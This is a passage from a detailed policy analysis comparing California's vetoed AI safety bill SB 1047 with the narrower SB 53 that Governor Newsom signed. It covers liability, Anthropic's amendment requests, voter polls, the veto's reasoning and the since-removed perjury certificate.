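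Supporters wanted to put the promises into law because companies could break them. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) warned that commitments could change with a company's leadership or under pressure from competitors. Anthropic told Newsom that some companies still had no plan and others had been vague about theirs. It also said that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) added that a legal duty would put careful and careless companies on an equal footing.

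In CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice accused Google and Meta of "showing their hand" by lobbying against a bill that would hold them to their promises. This is a little unfair, because a company can intend to keep a promise and still not want a prosecutor to interpret it. In a July 23 letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) said that its leaders had spent months drafting its own policy and still found "many ambiguities" the first time they applied it to a product launch. A company can revise a voluntary policy when it finds ambiguities, but under SB 1047 a court might have had to decide what the policy should have said.

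The bill also required annual outside audits and incident reports to the state within 72 hours, neither of which the companies had promised the White House. Bengio and colleagues were more accurate than Wiener when they wrote that developers had committed to "many" of the bill's measures.

The two halves of the supporters' case are in some tension. If companies were already doing most of what the bill required, it would have been a small burden but would also have changed little. Most of the benefit would have come from companies that had made no promises or were about to break them, and those companies would have faced most of the burden.

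Supporters, including Wiener as well as Bengio and colleagues, preferred federal rules to state ones. But in his answer to OpenAI, Wiener said that if California had always waited for Congress, it would never have passed its data privacy law (Andrews, *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*).

### How much liability was new

Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the bill added very little liability, because anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer. California's general negligence rule, which the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. It applies to developers of models of any size. SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue and, according to Wiener, only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs".

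Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that existing liability was much narrower than this. Most software comes with a contract, and a 2022 California Supreme Court decision bars many negligence claims for "pure economic loss" between parties to a contract. The firm also listed what the bill would add, including protocols, audits, large fines and court orders to shut down or delete a model.

The point about contracts has little bearing on the harms the bill addressed. Pure economic loss means losing money without any injury or damage to property. Victims of a biological attack would have been injured or killed, and most would never have signed a contract with the developer. The rule might have mattered after a cyberattack that mainly caused a developer's customers to lose business. But SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that waived or shifted liability under the bill, removing some of the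 protection that contracts gave developers. That supports Andreessen Horowitz's conclusion that liability would have grown.

The firm was also right about the new duties and remedies. Negligence law lets victims sue after an injury, but it does not require anyone to publish a protocol or hire an auditor, and the state does not normally fine a company for negligence. Wiener's summary was wrong about the timing too. Under that summer's text, the state could seek fines before any harm occurred, as Anthropic complained in July, and even the final version did not require a catastrophe before the state could seek them.

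Wiener's argument about the standard of conduct was stronger. The California Legislature listed factors for judging reasonable care, such as the quality of a developer's protocol and how faithfully the developer followed it, and a court in an ordinary negligence case could consider much the same factors. The list's main effect would have been to give developers advance notice of what a court would consider. A good protocol would have been useful evidence in a developer's defense, though it would not have guaranteed a win. Because the list also included a comparison with other developers' protocols, the standard could have risen as competitors improved theirs.

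It is less clear whether existing law made developers responsible for crimes that other people commit with their models. Anthropic's July letter argued that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent this. Anthropic said AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse. It wanted the bill to make clear that developers share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, which would have been unnecessary if the law had already been clear.

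The bill also left other laws and remedies intact, so victims could still have sued, and they could have used the developer's published protocol and audit reports as evidence. SB 1047 would have held developers to a familiar standard of care, but it would have added new duties and let the state attorney general sue over violations.

### Anthropic's two letters

In July, Anthropic called its position "support if amended" and wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. It wanted to replace most of the bill's enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest skeptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in and accept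 the consequences if they were wrong.

Some of its requests made it into the August amendments and some did not:

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Drop the Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but the Government Operations Agency could issue guidance and binding rules for auditors |
| Count the quality of the protocol in judging reasonable care | Included |
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines required harm or imminent risk; injunctions did not |
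| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees, and to false statements or breaches of the protocol | Kept contractors and broader safety concerns |

On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had proposed. He wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". Amodei still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that badly designed audits would distract from safety. He also thought the bill's proponents had caused some of the opposition by paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

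Some people who wanted a strong law thought Anthropic had weakened it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group for AI regulation, surveyed 1,000 California voters in early August, before the amendments. According to AIPI's *Poll*, 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred and 17 percent preferred Anthropic's approach. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, accused the company of trying to "water it down". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that the change to enforcement significantly reduced the bill's protection.

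They had a point about fines. The cap depended on the cost of training, not the damage done, so after a disaster costing billions, most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages. A fine also can't help people who have already died in a catastrophe. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and the state might have enforced the wrong ones. But even under the amended bill, the attorney general could have gone to court before any harm occurred to make a developer write a protocol or submit to an audit, so it is an exaggeration to say that the amendments removed enforcement before harm.

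### The charge of misrepresentation

Supporters also accused their opponents of misleading people about the bill. *Lies and deception*, by the journalist Lovely, made the harshest version of this charge. Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for hazardous purposes, but the bill at the time required only "reasonable assurance". Lovely also described how such claims gained authority. Li repeated one about open-source models, Pelosi cited both Li and several members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. Lovely noted that Li's article did not disclose Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her company.

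Brookings, a Washington research institute, identified four misrepresentations of the bill. They concerned how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, what counted as perjury, whether the shutdown duty applied to models outside a developer's control, and which developers the bill covered. Brookings partly agreed with the critics about the shutdown duty. The June text limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but didn't limit it in the same way for the covered model itself, so a careful reader could have concluded that the duty applied to open models too. The August amendments fixed the wording. Brookings also accepted that the bill could make open release harder if a jury thought it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions.

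Most of the charge holds up, but not everyone who repeated a false claim was necessarily lying. The bill was long and changed ten times, so it was easy to misread, and supporters misread it too. Wiener wrongly said that fines were available only after a catastrophe. Brookings itself wrote that after the August amendments the attorney general could sue only when a critical harm had happened or was imminent, but the enrolled text allowed earlier injunctions and fines for lesser harms. The opponents' errors probably mattered more, because they frightened startup founders who had little to fear from the bill.

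### What the polls asked

Both sides claimed to have the public behind them. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found overwhelming support for the bill. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), a memo for the polling firm Bold Decision, reported more opposition than support. AIPI reported intermediate results in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, which it wrote with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

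| Poll (2024) | Sponsor | Sample | What the question contained | Support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Not named in its memo | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests, "reasonable safeguards", blackouts and biological weapons; no opposing arguments | 77% support; opposition not given |
| AIPI, July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% / 20% |
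| Rosenblatt, August | Not named in the memo; the California Chamber of Commerce defended it | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for small startups, companies leaving; no mention of safety risks | 28% / 46% |
| YouGov, September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Almost the same description as in May | 78% / 12% |
| AIPI with Ball, September | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's main duties and arguments from both sides | 62% / 25% |

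The 50-point gap in support between the YouGov and Bold Decision polls comes mostly from their questions. YouGov's respondents heard about disasters the bill might prevent but nothing about its costs. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), in which the poll's sponsor described itself as a co-sponsor of the bill, led with the 80 percent who wanted Newsom to sign it. That question had no "not sure" option. When AIPI offered one in July, 52 percent wanted him to sign, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent were unsure.

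Bold Decision first told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California, and then that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. A spokeswoman for the California Chamber of Commerce told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. The bill did contain the fines, but a developer would have had to spend $200 million on computing power for one model before a first fine could reach $20 million, and few people would call a company that spends that much a small startup.

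The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball is the best of these, because each side could object to the other's wording. Support fell from 62 to 54 percent when respondents heard more of the arguments, and to 48 percent when they heard which politicians, newspapers and companies were on each side. Opposition rose from 25 to 33 percent. Californians probably leaned in favor of the bill, but many had no firm opinion. The sponsors were wrong to list "77% of California voters" among their supporters based on a question that gave only one side.

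### What supporters predicted

Supporters' predictions deserve the same scrutiny as opponents' warnings. Supporters expected compliance to be cheap. Bengio called the requirements "light". Anthropic, which had applied its own policy to two major product launches, considered such policies a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. Neither gave a dollar figure. Bengio made an exception for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, saying compliance for them would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise".

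Supporters also expected companies to stay in California. Wiener wrote in July that people predict an exodus whenever California regulates something and that "it never works out that way". Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd that large developers would give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests. Because of the veto, neither this prediction nor the opponents' warnings could be tested directly.

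The prediction of serious danger applied whether or not the bill passed. Bengio and colleagues saw a "real possibility" that catastrophic risks would emerge "within years, rather than decades", and expected the case for the bill to become more obvious within a year, as more capable models came out. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. That was a claim about what models would be able to do, so the absence of a catastrophe would not refute it. The three years end in August 2027, so the incidents of 2026 fall within the period.

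## The governor's veto and the narrower law he signed

While SB 1047 was on his desk, Newsom talked about it mostly as a question of competitiveness. At a Salesforce conference in San Francisco on September 17, 2024, he said he worried about its "chilling effect" on AI development, as reported in Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He was also trying to distinguish AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones.

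Newsom sounded undecided about SB 1047 at a conference twelve days before he vetoed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he described watching two leaders in the field argue backstage about whether he should sign. With a bill this divisive, he said, it "depends on who the last person on the call was". His official reasons for the veto were rather different from these remarks.

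### Is size a poor measure of danger?

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the main question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their "actual risks". He thought SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, while smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.

The governor was right that specialized models might be dangerous. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 11 hearing, describes a 2022 experiment on an AI system for designing drugs. Researchers changed the system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including some new molecules that may be deadlier than any known agent. A specialized tool like this would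 almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's thresholds.

A size threshold doesn't imply that everything below it is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, mentions that the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Smaller banks can fail too, but regulators start with the largest because their failure would do the most damage. The case for starting with the largest AI models is similar, because new capabilities have usually appeared in them first and their developers can afford to test them.

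Newsom also presented size and actual risk as alternatives, but SB 1047 used both. Size determined which developers had to assess their models, and the remaining risk determined whether they could release them. A law based on risk alone would need a way to measure every model's risk, and Bommasani and colleagues described the available techniques as "nascent and ad hoc".

Newsom's point works better as a complaint about adaptability. The state agency that would have updated SB 1047's compute figures could not have lowered the $100 million cost floor, so the Legislature would have had to pass another law to cover a $20 million model that could help someone build a biological weapon. This possibility looked more realistic by 2025. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers needed less and less computing power to reach a given level of performance, and that some recent progress came from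 using more computing power when a model runs, which a threshold based on training does not count.

An amendment could have fixed this, but according to KQED, Wiener said the governor's office did not engage with his office on the bill as it moved through the Legislature. The veto also left California without catastrophic-risk rules for models of any size. Newsom might have feared that legislators would consider the problem solved after passing one law, but the bill could have included a warning against that. SB 53 includes one, a finding that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require more legislation.

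### Would rules about use have worked better?

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored where a model was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection has some merit. Two reporters quoted on thezvi, a blog by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, pointed out that small models sometimes make important decisions about electrical grids or medical records, while large ones may just answer customers' questions. Rules for power companies and hospitals would cover the systems making those decisions, whatever their size, and the state would know whom to inspect.

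Such rules would do much less about deliberate misuse, for the same reason Ng's motor analogy failed: there may be no regulated business between the developer and the criminal. Mowshowitz argued that people can quickly adapt a general-purpose model to almost any use, and that nobody can enforce limits on use once the weights are public. He concluded that only the developer can prevent the worst outcomes. That goes a bit too far, since the controls on physical tools that Lofgren and Eshoo wanted could also help. But Newsom wanted to protect the public from catastrophes, and rules about use would have missed the first one on SB 1047's list, a weapon of mass destruction made with a model's help.

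The phrase about "basic functions" was also misleading. SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer of the model, and a business that used the model to summarize emails would have had none. Rules about use would have placed the burden on that business. Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, warned about this burden after the veto, pointing out that one of Newsom's own executive orders already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

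### How much evidence was enough?

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face "severe consequences". But he would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis", by which he seems to have meant a study of what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. He mentioned state agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure and the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks.

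Newsom's demand for evidence was a reasonable objection to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a court would have needed reliable evidence to enforce the ban. But the duties to test models, publish protocols and report incidents would have produced some of the evidence he wanted, so it was a poor objection to them. The experts he appointed also took a broader view of evidence than he seemed to. They wrote that predictions and simulations count as evidence, along with observed harms, and that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm.

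### What Newsom left out

In his veto message, Newsom did not raise any of the opponents' four warnings, which concerned criminal charges, open-source models, burdens on startups and companies leaving the state. The closest he came was a single mention that the bill might curtail innovation. He also rejected the argument, made by OpenAI and several members of Congress, that states should leave the risks of AI to the federal government. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did not act.

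Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Newsom had publicly worried that the bill would do too much, then said he vetoed it partly because it covered too little. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill, and was really responding to lobbying, concern for the industry or his own presidential ambitions.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on lobbying the state about SB 1047 and dozens of other measures. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. But Newsom didn't always side with the industry. In 2024 he also signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, which the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed. The law he signed a year after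 the veto is better evidence of his objections to SB 1047 than his donors are.

### The working group and "trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked a group of experts to help the state design better rules. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Li had campaigned against SB 1047, so she was not an obviously neutral choice. But the experts who reviewed the group's draft report included Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Stoica, who had criticized it. The group published the draft in March 2025, invited public comments and released the final report on June 17, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

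Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse or oppose any bill. Their main principle was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should use developers' expertise, because developers know their models best, but outsiders should be able to check developers' claims. They based this principle partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew their products were dangerous and misrepresented the evidence, but they were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

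Their recommendations went well beyond asking companies to publish more:

- Independent researchers should have legal protection when they test models, because companies' terms of service often allow the company to ban them.
- Whistleblower laws could cover dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no law.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to. The list of reportable harms should start out narrow and grow with experience.
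- Thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary", and the state should be able to change both the numbers and what they measure.

The report also cited newer evidence of risk, including a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. This evidence fit the prediction by Bengio and colleagues in August 2024 that the case for regulation would look more obvious within a year, though it did not prove that a catastrophe was coming.

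### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The Senate passed an early version on May 28 and the Assembly passed the bill on September 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

In July, the Assembly privacy committee was still adding to the bill. The committee's earlier analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), shows that the amendments would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

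The amendments of September 5 cut much of this back. According to the committee's September analysis, they responded to opponents' concerns by making these changes, among others:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The requirement for outside audits disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, although developers below it kept a few light duties.
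- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a large developer.
- Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, and would instead send summaries to the state in confidence.
- False statements made reasonably and in good faith became exempt.

Wiener also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July text would have required a developer to report any theft of a foundation model's weights, but the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. This is a serious gap, because the state could do the most good by hearing about a theft before anyone has used the stolen model. At least one change made the law broader. In July, the definition of catastrophic risk required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the final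 law lowered the threshold for deaths or injuries to 50.

The Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29–8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), almost the same margin as its 30–9 vote for SB 1047 a year earlier.

### The two laws side by side

The table compares the enrolled version of SB 1047 with SB 53 as Newsom signed it, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
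|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power; large fine-tunes of covered models also counted | More than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning; no minimum cost |
| Who is covered | Developers of covered models; operators of large computing clusters | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
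| Published framework | A protocol whose protections had to amount to reasonable care | A framework describing the company's own approach, which it must follow; a report on each new model |
| Audits | Independent and annual, from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown before training began | No requirement |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours; no injury necessary | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, usually only after actual harm; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
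| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, officers and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| False statements | A signed annual compliance statement, no longer under penalty of perjury | A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; damages available | No new standard of care; existing law still applies |
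| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent; only after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation; no harm necessary |

In most rows of the table, SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have set a standard of conduct, while SB 53 mainly requires large developers to describe their own standards and follow them. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework with very modest precautions and following it. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that those precautions were inadequate.

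The penalties are also much smaller. For the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, a first fine could have reached about $10 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

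SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish its framework even if nobody is hurt, which SB 1047's penalty clause did not allow. Large developers also have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. And because SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, it will reach cheaper models as computing prices fall.

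Some summaries overstate the law's scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists contractors among those the law protects from retaliation, but the September amendments had removed that protection for contractors.

### The same threshold, a year later

Newsom had objected to regulating models by the amount of computation used to train them, but SB 53 also does this, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His other complaints about SB 1047's design apply to SB 53 too. It leaves out small, specialized models, since a "frontier model" must be both very large and designed for general use, and it doesn't consider whether a company uses its model in a hospital or to write advertisements.

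The narrower law is even less adaptable than SB 1047 in one respect, because no state agency can reset its compute threshold. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027.

SB 53's revenue test is the kind of threshold Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against. They warned against thresholds based on general features of a company because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can develop powerful models. Such thresholds can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by requiring the company to have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, but the first problem remains.

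In his veto message, Newsom criticized what SB 1047 measured, but SB 53 measures much the same thing. The burden on companies changed far more between the two bills, which fits his remarks about competitiveness better than it fits his official reasons. His change of position can still be defended. Every threshold includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and including a harmless model matters less if companies only have to publish documents. He could reasonably have thought that 10^26 operations was good enough for a disclosure law but too crude for one with audits, damages and limits on release, although he did not make that argument in the veto message.

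Newsom could also say, accurately, that he had asked for expert analysis and received it. SB 53 follows the report on published safety practices, incident reporting and, to some extent, whistleblowers. It follows the report's "trust but verify" principle less well. Whistleblowers and the ban on false statements may help expose a dishonest company, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its work. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, but the law sets no standard for how it does this.

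Newsom later signed SB 813, which addresses part of this gap. It creates a system of independent organizations to assess AI models, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Developers can choose whether to take part.

### Why Newsom signed, and who wanted him to

Newsom said that SB 53 struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). ArcaMax reported that he also said it worked with AI companies without "submitting to industry". The working group's leaders were a little more reserved, and wrote that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. This time the governor's office had been involved before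 the bill reached his desk, and Wiener thanked Newsom for helping to refine it.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) now treated the lack of a comprehensive national AI policy as a reason for California to act. He offered the law as a blueprint for other places and asked the Legislature to align it with any future federal standards that were at least as protective. SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with suitable federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

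Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter reprinted in the committee's September analysis, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company said the bill would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

SB 53 includes several things Anthropic had asked for in July 2024 but did not get in SB 1047. Companies have 15 days to report incidents, cloud providers do not have to check their customers, and the state does not judge the content of a safety plan. But SB 53 leaves a company's liability for a poor plan to existing law, so its deterrent is weaker than the one Anthropic originally proposed.

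OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, but neither appears under its own name in the committee's September list of supporters and opponents of SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, which had Meta as a member the year before, opposed the bill. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, were willing to drop their opposition if the bill was changed further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations, and they thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a "paperwork error". The final law ties each penalty to the severity of the violation, which partly addresses that complaint. The groups also said companies might not know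 all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The law lets a developer amend its report later.

They objected mainly that SB 53 focused on the developer's size instead of the model's risk. They quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek and argued that small companies could build dangerous models too. A year earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom that SB 1047 would hurt startups. Someone could consistently hold both views only by supporting rules based on how dangerous a model is, and the working group had found that nobody could yet measure that reliably.

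## Would developers have faced criminal charges?

Until August 2024, SB 1047 had a clause requiring certification under penalty of perjury, which would have made it a crime for a senior officer of an AI company to lie to the state about a model's dangers. The warning about jail came from this clause. No version of the bill made it a crime to overlook a danger. Wiener removed the clause before the final votes, and the bill that reached Newsom had no criminal penalties of its own.

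### How the perjury clause came and went

Lying in a document signed "under penalty of perjury" is a crime, much like lying under oath in court. At first, the bill required this only of developers that wanted to avoid most of its duties. Under the April 8 text, they had to certify before training why they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. Other developers had to send the state an annual certificate of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury. The April 16 text, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extended the perjury requirement to the annual certificate.

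By June 5 the California Legislature had three such certificates in the bill. One supported a claim to the exemption before training, another reported the results of tests after training, and the third was the annual certificate. The June 20 amendments removed the exemption, but the annual certificate stayed. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. According to the text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed with its analysis, it had to include:

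- the nature and size of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or enable, and the outcome of the company's own assessment;
- the risk that the company could follow its safety and security protocol and still fail to prevent those harms;
- how the signing officer had checked that the company was complying, including which materials the officer had reviewed.

The Legislature's lawyers wrote in their summary at the top of the bill that it expanded "the scope of the crime of perjury" and so imposed a cost on local governments. The opposition blog From the New World quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that counties could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on jailing people as a result. The estimate did not specify what conduct would count as perjury.

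The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill with amendments on August 15, and the new text followed on August 19, according to the legislative history at Plural Policy. An officer still had to sign an annual statement, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The statement's contents were nearly the same, and it was now addressed to the attorney general. The California Legislature's enrolled text also no longer includes the note about local costs.

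### Could someone go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse?

Y Combinator's letter, as quoted by Silicon Republic, claimed that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" and called this a standard of product liability. But product liability concerns the harm a product does, while perjury concerns whether a statement was honest. A developer could therefore commit perjury about a model that never hurt anyone, or commit none even though the model caused a disaster.

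Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person who signs a statement under penalty of perjury commits a crime if they willfully state as true something material that they know is false. "Material" roughly means important enough to matter to the document's purpose. Brookings and Wiener both based their criticism of Y Combinator on this knowledge requirement. Wiener wrote that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". Someone who fails to anticipate a misuse cannot be lying about it, because they do not know about it.

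Neither of them mentioned section 125 of the same code, which treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who certified that a model could not possibly help anyone make a weapon, without knowing whether this was true, might have faced a perjury charge. But an honest belief is still a defense, and the certificate required an assessment of risk, not a guarantee, so an officer could safely have written "we think this is unlikely, for these reasons."

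Y Combinator's claim came closest to being right under the June 5 text, which was current until just before the letter was reported in the news. A developer that claimed the exemption had to explain, under penalty of perjury, why a model it had not yet trained would lack hazardous capabilities even after other people modified it, which included anticipating misuse. If the developer ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, the exemption was "unreasonable" and the developer lost its protection. But losing the exemption was not a criminal penalty, and claiming it was optional. The text also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

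The letter was also misleading about who was at risk. In the bill, a "developer" was usually a company. One senior officer would have had to sign the annual certificate, not the engineers who wrote the software.

Some opponents went further than Y Combinator. Brookings quoted a claim that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. The division could review certificates and advise the attorney general, but it could not charge anyone. Chamber of Progress warned that if a hacker attached malicious code to a harmless email written by an AI model, the model's developer might be investigated for perjury. It compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang, but the developer would have committed perjury only by knowingly lying to the state.

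Y Combinator's claim, as worded, was therefore false under every version of the bill.

### Three certificates

The source of the risk is easier to see in the case of an officer about to sign the annual certificate under the July text.

Suppose the officer writes that the model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, because it did badly on every test of that ability. A year later, a terrorist uses it to build one. The forecast was wrong, but the officer believed it and described the tests accurately, so the officer did not commit perjury. The attorney general could still have sued the company over its precautions.

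Suppose the company's testers had persuaded the model to give working instructions for a nerve agent, and the officer knew this but certified that testing had found nothing serious. This could well have been perjury, because the certificate had to give the outcome of the assessment, the officer knew the true outcome, and that outcome was clearly material. If the officer had left the test out instead, perjury would have been harder to prove, because it requires a false statement and silence usually isn't one. But the officer would also have been certifying that the company met the bill's requirements, which included disclosing that outcome.

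The hardest case is a risk that the officer thought remote. An analyst might write a memo warning that the model could help attackers shut down part of the power grid, and the officer might read it, disagree and leave the risk out. In its August 2 letter, a16z warned that officers could face criminal liability for omitting some dire consequence "regardless of likelihood". But the clause it quoted covered only harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable". An officer who honestly thought the risk too far-fetched to meet that description would not have lied.

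The memo would look terrible if the grid then went down, and a prosecutor might argue that the officer had believed it all along. That would be hard to prove beyond a reasonable doubt without a revealing email or a witness. A conviction therefore seems unlikely, but an officer might understandably worry about an investigation.

### The narrower warning about fear of prosecution

a16z's version of the warning didn't depend on anyone being convicted. Officers would have had to sign their names to uncertain estimates, such as how large a harm might be or how likely the company's protocol was to fail. a16z predicted that fear of prosecution would discourage AI development. It also expected lawyers to tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

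a16z was right that the July text created criminal liability. Wiener had called it misleading to say that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases", and had told Y Combinator that developers' criminal exposure "simply does not exist in the bill". But in the same letter he accepted that people who intentionally lied to the state would be criminally liable, which is one of the cases a16z could have meant.

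The firm was wrong about the timing, however. It complained that companies would have to swear to the risks of their products before selling them, but the annual certificate applied only while a model was in use or available to others. The requirement that developers sign a certificate before training had been removed from the bill in June.

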